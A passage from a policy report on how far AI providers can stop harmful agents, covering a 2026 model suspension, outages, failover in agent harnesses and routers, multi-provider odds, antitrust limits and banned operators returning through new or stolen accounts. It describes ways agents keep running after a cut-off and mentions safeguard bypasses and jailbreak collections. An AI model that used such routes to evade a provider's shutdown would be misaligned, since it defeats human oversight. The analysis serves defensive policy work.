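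Attackers can also split their work across several companies. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received some of the requests, so a ban by one would have stopped only part of the operation unless that company also told the other what to look for.

Malware that calls a hosted model can be easier to trace to an account, because it has to carry a key or fetch one. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described an example called LameHug in July 2025, which got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model served through Hugging Face. If the key is inside the program, anyone who captures a copy can report the key, and the host can look up the account without searching its logs for the attack. Revoking the key stops new commands from the model on every infected computer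 that uses it, including those whose owners don't know they are infected. It doesn't remove the malware or recover the files already sent.

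## What happened when providers did cut off access?

When a provider bans a hostile customer, as Anthropic did during the espionage campaign, the public seldom learns what that customer did next. Cut-offs that affect ordinary customers are better documented. In 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model from everybody, and OpenClaw users lost the cheap subscriptions that many of them had been using to run their agents. OpenAI notified the maker of a popular coding tool that it would be cut off. Outages of hosted models are also frequent enough for an economist to study their effects.

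### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on June 12 to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied.

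Americans lost access too, although the order didn't cover them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded the cut-off with a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute (Willison, 2026). The model replied at 9:57pm, and the next request failed at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This record covers only one account, and other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. Willison's service went from normal to none in about a minute. The provider presumably spent the rest of the time reading the order, deciding how to comply and contacting the companies that resell the model.

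IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a claim, made to Fortune by a source familiar with Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, Willison kept his access for about three hours after the deadline. Anthropic's statement was public by 9:01pm, when Willison quoted it and Fable 5 still worked for him, so anyone following the news had almost an hour to prepare. That hardly matters for people writing ordinary software, but a hostile operator could use the hour to finish a job or move it elsewhere.

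Willison's test ended with this error: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Opus 4.8 was the strongest Claude model still on general sale, and Willison could access it with the same API key.

### Resellers stopped the same night

Large cloud companies and routers also sold Fable 5, and their customers lost access within a few hours too. Amazon posted a notice at 9:26pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended the model that day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and Vercel announced the same for its router in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. The web-hosting company Netlify told its customers only at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). Netlify attributed the failures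 to Anthropic's suspension, which suggests that customers could lose the model without their reseller doing anything.

| Route to Fable 5 | Withdrawn (Eastern time) | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 9:59pm, June 12, for Willison | July 1 |
| Amazon's Bedrock | Notice at 9:26pm, June 12 | Soon after July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | June 12 | July 1 |

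Access returned less uniformly. Anthropic restored it on its own platforms on July 1 and promised it to the big cloud providers "as quickly as possible"; *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that their customers got it soon afterwards. Copilot regained access on July 1, according to a GitHub post that TraeAI reproduced. Zheng (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that Vercel's customers also regained access that day.

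This is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model from the whole market in one evening, but much weaker evidence that it can ban a customer. Anthropic asked Amazon to remove a model, which Amazon could identify by name. To shut out one hostile operator everywhere, Anthropic would have to help each reseller work out which of its customers was that operator.

The suspension later became slightly more precise. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. A list of named organisations is far easier to apply than a rule about every user's nationality, but this list came only after two weeks.

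### Most of the visible work moved to Opus 4.8

The best evidence of where users went comes from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By default, Claude Code credits the model that helped with a change. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used these credits to follow 297 developers who started using Fable 5 in its first three days.

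During those three days, 82.3% of the pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. During the suspension that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. The developers didn't slow down, averaging 4.8 pull requests a day each before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, counting those with and without a credit. Projects also accepted about the same share of the changes. The share accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the margin of error includes zero.

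These figures don't show how most of the pull requests were produced. Only about 7% of the developers' pull requests during the suspension credited Claude, and the rest could have come from GPT, an open-weight model or a person. The share had risen from about 7% before Fable 5's release to 16.5% in its first three days. Some developers may have switched to a competitor during the suspension, but the return to the earlier level looks more like the end of initial enthusiasm. Acceptance is also a rough measure, because in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% of those accepted were accepted by the same person who opened them.

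This cut-off was also easy to cope with, because Fable 5 was three days old and few people could have rebuilt their work around it. On Copilot's business plans, the model was off until an administrator turned it on. An operator who has spent a year adjusting an agent to one model might find a cut-off harder to cope with.

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June traffic from companies using Vercel's router. Within four days of its release, Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 to Opus 4.8. Vercel doesn't trace where those requests went afterwards. Anthropic's share of spending was 61% in June, down from 65% in May but in line with April, so customers evidently didn't abandon the company.

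GLM 5.2, an open-weight model meant for long agent tasks and priced at about a fifth of Opus 4.8, became available on Vercel on June 16, four days into the suspension. Its daily traffic there grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. Open-weight models had been growing more popular on Vercel since April, and a cheap new model would have attracted customers even without the suspension, though some of the traffic could be work that would have gone to Fable 5.

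What happened to agents in the middle of a task is less clear. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests quietly fell back to another model. The State of AI is a minor outlet, however. Willison's script got an error rather than a substitute model, so the result probably depended on the product.

Many users were slow to return to Fable 5. In the first two weeks of July, only 26.9% of the pull requests crediting Claude named it. That figure is low partly because one prolific developer's credit line left out the model, but even among pull requests that named a model, the share was only about 41%. Fable 5 had returned with a stricter filter, which sent some routine coding requests to Opus 4.8, and with new limits on subscribers' use. Willison also points to its cost, citing Ramp's figures for July,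 in which Opus 4.8 accounted for the largest share of spending on Anthropic's models. The suspension may therefore have had some lasting effect on the use of Fable 5, but Hua could detect hardly any effect on the amount of work.

### Did the suspension remove the dangerous ability?

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model.

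Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had an interest in this result. If the result is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same things with another model the next morning. Kimi is an open-weight family, so even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acting together couldn't have prevented this. If Fable 5 did have a dangerous skill that no other model had, the suspension was very effective against that skill, because Anthropic held the weights and the resellers complied. Withdrawing a model works much better for removing an ability that only that model has than for stopping the agents that use it.

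### OpenClaw loses its subscriptions

Anthropic tightened its restrictions on OpenClaw over the first months of 2026 for reasons of cost and capacity. Many owners had connected their agents to Claude through flat-rate subscriptions, which start at $20 a month. Even an agent that checked for work every hour and found none could use 72 million tokens a month.

In April Anthropic closed this route. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced the change on X late on a Friday, and that owners scrambled over the weekend. They could keep using every Claude model if they paid by use, with either an API key or a new "extra usage" scheme. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI, said he had pressed Anthropic to reconsider, and he shared workarounds. Some owners began looking into local models.

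Anthropic's cutoff was a weak off-switch, though the company never meant it as one. It affected only agents that used a subscription, and owners could restart them on the same model by paying for access outside the subscription. Axios does not report how many owners paid, moved elsewhere or gave up.

Metered pricing would also stop the wrong agents. People would first shut down assistants that check an inbox all day for little benefit, since these aren't worth the bill, while a fraudster whose agent brings in more than it costs would keep paying.

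### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, an OpenAI competitor in AI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it made this decision because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and it proposes November 12 as the shut-off date.

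OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, so that developers would have as much time as possible. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. The announcement is therefore better evidence of how a provider treats a large customer than of what agents do when they lose access to their models.

Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. It had reason to play down the loss, but even if the figure were several times higher, most of its agents would be unaffected. Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. When a provider drops a customer for commercial reasons, its rivals gain by taking the business. They would have less reason to take it if they knew the customer's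 agents were attacking hospitals.

### Outages are the commonest cut-offs

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026. Among disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, it lists 303 at Anthropic, totalling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totalling 887 hours. These disruptions averaged roughly 40 hours a month at each company.

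Many of these disruptions are mild. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) records four and a half hours of Copilot errors on July 16, caused by a fault at the model's supplier. On average 1.4% of requests failed, with a peak of 31%, and users could avoid the problem by picking another model or letting Copilot choose. Some failures start at companies outside the AI industry. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of office workers who gave up AI for four days, mentions that ChatGPT went down in November 2025 when Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, failed.

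Frequent outages give operators a commercial reason to keep a second model ready. A backup kept for outages also makes a deliberate cut-off by one provider less effective.

Wu also measured what happens to automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. They are useful to study because the blockchain records both the installation of a new trading program and the trades it makes. Wu compared days with an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI with days without one:

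- On the day of the disruption, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell by about a third.
- It was down by about a third again two days later, probably because work that the outage had interrupted at an earlier stage was now late.
- On the third day the estimate rose above normal, though with a wide margin of error. Over all four days, releases were about 15% below normal.

The same people's other software showed no clear drop, which suggests that they were writing the missing trading programs with AI. Programs already running were hardly affected. During outage hours across all the AI developers in the registry, trades exploiting price differences between exchanges ran at 99% of their usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did run well below normal, but they come in bursts when prices move, and Wu found that the shortfall didn't consistently begin and end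 with the outages.

These traders aren't AI agents. They decide in milliseconds, while a call to a hosted model takes seconds, so they must run without one. But they show that software built with AI can keep running after the provider cuts off access.

Wu's data don't show who switched to another provider, but releases of new programs fell by a third, which suggests that not every developer moved to another AI model within the hour. Hua's developers lost no measurable output, but they still had Opus 4.8 on the same account, whereas an outage can make all of a provider's models unavailable. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, although writing code for GitHub and releasing trading programs are also different work.

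### What resistance would change

| Case | Reach | Speed | Precision | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Complete for the two models | Under five hours from the order | Very low | 19 days for Fable 5, but little sign that work stopped |
| OpenClaw subscriptions | Only agents on flat-rate plans | Over a weekend | High by payment method, none by conduct | Weak, since owners could pay |
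| Cursor | Perhaps 5% of one product's traffic | 76 days' notice | One company, but all its users | Weak, since other models remained |
| Outages | Varies, up to all of a provider's customers | Immediate | None | Usually hours |

The cutoffs scored low for lasting effect partly because of choices the providers made. Anthropic pointed Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8 and offered OpenClaw's owners another way to pay, and OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice it could. A provider trying to stop dangerous agents would block them from all its models and wouldn't publish a statement an hour beforehand, so in that respect these cases understate what a provider could do.

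These cases also overstate how well cutting off access works, because nobody in them was trying very hard to get around it. Steinberger's workarounds came closest to resistance, but they were meant to save money. No one had prepared stolen keys or accounts under other names, as a hostile operator might, and no agent copied itself to new machines faster than a provider could find its accounts.

When an agent does harm by mistake, whether changing its model stops the harm depends on the source of the mistake. If a fault in Fable 5 had made agents delete files, moving them to Opus 4.8 would probably have stopped the deletions. But if the owner had written a careless instruction, Opus 4.8 would have received the same instruction and might well have kept deleting files. Anthropic would have had to refuse service to the owner's account to stop that agent.

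No other provider joined any of these cut-offs. OpenAI and Google kept selling their models while Fable 5 was offline, and Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity when OpenAI announced it was leaving. The estimate that three companies could stop most of the prominent agents made outside China depends on all three refusing service at once, and no event in 2026 tested whether they would.

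## Can a stopped agent carry on with another provider?

An agent that loses one provider can switch to another that will serve it. Many agents can do this without their owner because their software has failover, which automatically moves a failed request to another key, model or provider. Failover is meant for outages, but it can respond to a ban in much the same way.

### Failover in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains what the agent tries and in what order. Suppose an owner's agent runs on Claude, with keys from two Anthropic accounts, and the owner has listed a GPT model and the open-weight GLM-5 as backups. If Anthropic closes the first account, OpenClaw does the following:

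1. It stops using the dead key for ten minutes and tries the key from the second account. The pause is short because some providers briefly return the same error during outages.
2. If Anthropic has closed that account too, OpenClaw sends the request to the GPT model.
3. If OpenAI also refuses, it tries GLM-5.
4. If every model on the list fails, it reports the failure to the owner.

OpenClaw uses a backup model only for the current turn. On the next turn it tries Claude first again, so the agent goes back to Claude if Anthropic reopens the account.

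An agent whose key is revoked switches to another key or model almost immediately, but a rate limit can delay it for longer. When a provider rate-limits OpenClaw, it makes up to ten attempts before switching, normally waiting at most 30 seconds between them. A provider that wants a few minutes to examine a suspicious account might therefore do better to throttle it than to close it.

When its keys fail, the agent can switch to another model only if its owner has set up a list of backups. If the user has picked a particular model for a conversation, OpenClaw reports the failure and doesn't switch to another model. There is no public count of owners who have set up backups.

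If the provider accepts the key but declines a request because of its content, OpenClaw ends the turn and doesn't try an unrelated model. The one exception is that it can retry some of OpenAI's cybersecurity refusals once, on another OpenAI model. Declining a dangerous request therefore stops the agent for that turn, but if the provider bans the account instead, OpenClaw can send the same request to a competitor.

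### Failover in a router

OpenRouter has two kinds of failover. The first, which is on by default, keeps the same model but changes the company that serves it. OpenRouter prefers companies without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then favours cheaper ones. It weights each company by the inverse square of its price, so one charging $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to be tried first as one charging $3.

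The second kind switches to a different model, and customers have to turn it on by listing models in order of preference. OpenRouter goes through the list once and returns the last error if every model fails.

| What goes wrong | OpenClaw | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is down or limits the rate | Retries, then other keys, then the next model | Another company serving the same model, then the next model |
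| The provider revokes the customer's key | Other keys, then the next model | Not among its listed triggers |
| The model is unavailable everywhere | The next model | The next model |
| The provider declines the content | Ends the turn, with one exception | The next model |

The last row matters most for safety. OpenRouter suggests switching to an unfiltered model when a filtered one refuses to reply. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, from the documentation of another router, LiteLLM, describes a separate list of backups for requests that violate a provider's content policy. These features help a novelist whose crime scene sets off a filter, but also someone whose agent is planning a real crime. However, OpenRouter switches only when it receives an error. If the model declines in an ordinary reply, OpenRouter returns that reply and doesn't try another model.

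A list of backups inside OpenRouter doesn't help if OpenRouter closes the account or breaks down. It broke down for about 50 minutes in August 2025 after a database failure.

### What moves with the agent

After a refusal, the agent still has its files, saved conversation and passwords, so the new model can continue where the old one stopped.

After switching providers, the agent may be less capable and may lose any tools that ran on the old provider's servers. Instructions that the owner refined for one model may also work less well with another. The next request may cost more because the old provider may have cached the conversation. OpenClaw tries to preserve this saving by using the same key throughout a conversation. The agent could still sort email despite these losses, but they could ruin a long and difficult task.

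Failover is a particular problem when an agent is doing harm because of a careless instruction, since the new model receives the same instruction. OpenClaw sends the owner one message about the switch in a private chat and none in group chats, and an owner who is asleep won't see it. A cut-off that would have stopped the agent until morning may stop it for only a few seconds.

A fairly simple remedy for these agents would be for providers to agree on an error code meaning "stopped for safety", which harnesses could treat as OpenClaw already treats a final refusal. Most owners would have no reason to remove this feature, but a hostile operator could easily do so, so it would not prevent deliberate harm.

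### The arithmetic of several providers

An agent with accounts at several companies stops only if all of them refuse to serve it. Suppose an operator uses three providers, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of cutting the agent off within a day. The chance that all three do so is 0.8³, or 0.51. If the operator also has accounts at ten inference hosts that each act with probability 0.5, the chance that all thirteen companies act is 0.8³ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,000.

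These probabilities are illustrative, and the assumption of independence makes a great difference to the result:

| Assumption | Chance that every company refuses within a day |
|---|---|
| Three providers decide independently | 0.51 |
| Three providers and ten hosts decide independently | 0.0005 |
| One shared alert decides the matter for all thirteen | Up to 0.5 |
| All thirteen receive a legal order, and each obeys with probability 0.95 | 0.51 |
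| Eleven receive the order, and two hosts abroad each act with probability 0.5 | 0.14 |

With the shared alert, each company is as likely to act as before, but they all act on the same occasions. This can raise the chance of stopping the agent a thousandfold, though not above 0.5, because each company still acts only half the time.

The calculation underestimates the chance of stopping most agents. Few people have accounts at thirteen companies, and an agent with two providers stops with probability 0.64. If the task needs one of the best closed models, the ten hosts are no use to the agent and the probability returns to 0.51. But the calculation may overestimate the chance of stopping a determined attacker, who can open an account at an eleventh host.

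It also leaves out the delay before a new provider detects the harm. When an agent moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI sees a new customer with no history of bad behaviour. Unless Anthropic has warned it, OpenAI has to detect the harm from the beginning, and the agent can continue in the meantime.

### Why a provider might not join in

Most providers would probably be glad to cut off a lone fraudster if they had good evidence, since it would cost them very little and continuing to serve one could be embarrassing or lead to a lawsuit. Large customers are harder to refuse because a few of them bring in most of the revenue. If one provider refuses a large customer and its rivals don't, the rivals get the revenue and the agents keep running. Anthropic's offer of extra capacity to Cursor shows how quickly a rival can step in, although that dispute was commercial.

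Liability could encourage providers to act on warnings, but it could also discourage them from wanting to receive any, because a company that ignores a warning is probably in a worse legal position than one that never received it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear legal liability or losing ground to competitors.

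The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use this information to improve their monitoring, for example, or to prepare for incidents. The Forum's list of permitted uses doesn't include jointly cutting off a customer, but a member could use a warning to look for an attacker among its own customers and then decide for itself whether to ban them. That would be close to the shared alert in the calculation.

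The agreement is narrow, however. Its "threats" are attempts to get into or manipulate AI models, so an agent that uses a model in the ordinary way to defraud pensioners may not count. The Forum says in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It doesn't say how many accounts members closed as a result. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members. Most inference hosts are therefore outside the agreement, and they account for most of the difficulty in the calculation.

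Members have cooperated most visibly against distillation, training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Companies that hesitate to discuss the copying of their own products will probably also hesitate to discuss other people's agents.

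### What competition and privacy law allow

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without weighing any benefits, and judge most others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. This prohibition doesn't apply to a company that acts alone. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore each decide independently to ban the same customer, but a promise between them to do so would be an agreement between competitors to refuse a buyer.

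Antitrust enforcers have good reason to worry about such promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own agents, so jointly refusing to serve an independent harness could remove a competitor as well as a danger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts about coordinated delays to AI releases. One said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted the authorities to issue guidance.

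Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, and both agencies have since asked for public comments on what new ones should cover. Just Security says that official guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports one such lawsuit, although it concerns the pace of development and not cut-offs.

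Companies can most easily share information about an agent that breaks into computers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them from antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat for security purposes, and details of such an agent's attack could well qualify. The act wasn't written for fraud, harassment or an agent that nobody can control.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would go further. It would let companies share information and help each other with six kinds of AI risk, including a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, though they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other purpose. According to the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), boycotts would remain illegal, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department before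 any coordinated action. The bill would clearly allow a shared alert, but it is much less clear whether it would allow three providers to agree on a cut-off, or whether they could notify the department quickly enough to stop an agent that acts every few seconds.

It is uncertain whether Schiff's bill will pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations. But *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that in September, after Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, the FTC chairman said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions. Schiff's bill is narrower than a general exemption, but it may meet the same suspicion.

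Privacy law limits what an alert can contain, because a customer's name, payment details and conversations are personal data. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. In Europe, companies need a legal basis for passing on personal data, and preventing fraud can be one. Just Security mentions a proposal to share hashed prompts, along with details of accounts and networks. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can check whether they have received the same prompt without showing it to each other. An ordinary hash changes if even one word of the prompt changes, so hashes would work better against an agent that repeats itself than against an operator trying to avoid recognition.

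### Coming back under another account

A banned operator may not need another provider at all. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
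| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic says that a new account replaced each one it banned, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but doesn't say how long detection took in any of the three cases. Other companies that had seen the same actors gave Anthropic information that helped it identify some of those responsible, which is a reason to share such information.

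According to Just Security, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic didn't release Fable 5 until June, so if Kratsios is right, Moonshot regained access within months of the accusation. A lone fraudster would find it harder than these well-funded companies to obtain thousands of accounts, but would need only one at a time to run one agent.

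Even when a provider can't stop an operator from coming back, bans can still be effective if the provider finds new accounts quickly. Suppose an operator needs a day to replace a banned account. If the provider takes ten days to detect each new one, the agent runs about 91% of the time. If detection takes an hour, the agent runs 4% of the time.

An operator whose agent has been stopped can return by using a stolen key to someone else's account. Criminals sell this kind of access to hosted models, and in 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. A bill that large tends to alert the victim, who wants the key revoked as much as the provider does. A thief who uses little may go unnoticed for much longer. Banning the whole account also stops the victim's own agents, so revoking the stolen key is the better first step.

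### Checking who customers are

Providers could make it harder for banned customers to return by checking identities, so that a ban applies to a person or company and not just to an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Better information about customers could also make cut-offs more precise, and might have let American users keep Fable 5.

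Identity checks would mainly burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable documents, and others, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reasons not to connect their names to everything they ask a model. The provider would also have to store documents that thieves would want. A small developer who only wants to test an idea might give up or go to a host that requires only a payment card.

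Checking only heavy users would spare most people, but it might miss much of the fraud. The accounts Anthropic described averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an agent working at the typical pace on OpenRouter completes in under two hours. Some may have been much more active than average, but a threshold low enough to catch a typical account of this kind would also catch a great many ordinary agents.

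Identity checks also don't stop people from using stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed the check. And if only the big providers demand documents, hostile operators who can manage with an open-weight model will go to hosts that don't. Strict checks therefore make most sense for access those hosts can't match, such as the strongest closed models or versions with fewer safeguards. For ordinary accounts, providers should probably put the effort into finding linked accounts faster and warning each other about them.

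## How far behind hosted models are open-weight models?

An operator banned by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can still use an open-weight model, but loses some capability by switching. In early December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind the best hosted models in overall ability. For hacking, recent estimates of the gap range from four to seven months.

### Four ways to measure the gap

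The simplest measure is the difference in test scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. By early December, the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of Kimi, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew a lot in six weeks, and the scores don't show which tasks an agent would fail after switching to Kimi.

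The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses points that are easier to interpret. In its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that equals 0.5 when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability pulls ahead. On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so their odds differ by a factor of about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

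People more often quote the gap in months, counted from when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

A third measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on largely software tasks and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

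Open-weight models are much cheaper than the big closed models for the same work, but not always cheaper than the small ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, cost $0.28. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

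### The newest figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on December 3 with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

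Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its own index and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* covers hacking. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both overall ability and hacking.

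| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long simulated attacks | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Several | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
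| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each date | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. Unless another open-weight model had overtaken it on this index, the lag was more than six months by November 3. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out the next day, and that model was only 64 days behind. An operator who leaves a hosted model just after a big open-weight release therefore loses much less capability than one who leaves just before.

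The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about two months behind rather than eight. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test questions can end up in the training data, so private tests probably better predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar work.

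The older estimates show no steady trend. Epoch AI put the average overall lag at three months in October 2025, slightly less than its figure for 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Estimates of past lags also depend on the tests used. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, matching the closed models of that May. SemiAnalysis, using other tests, found that open-weight models didn't match GPT-4o, also from May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 came out in December.

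Extrapolating such a trend is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the rate at which open-weight models were catching up on the Intelligence Index to predict that one would match the best closed models on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a 93-day lag on that same day.

### Agent tasks and question answering

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why one number for the gap can mislead. All the scores below are percentages.

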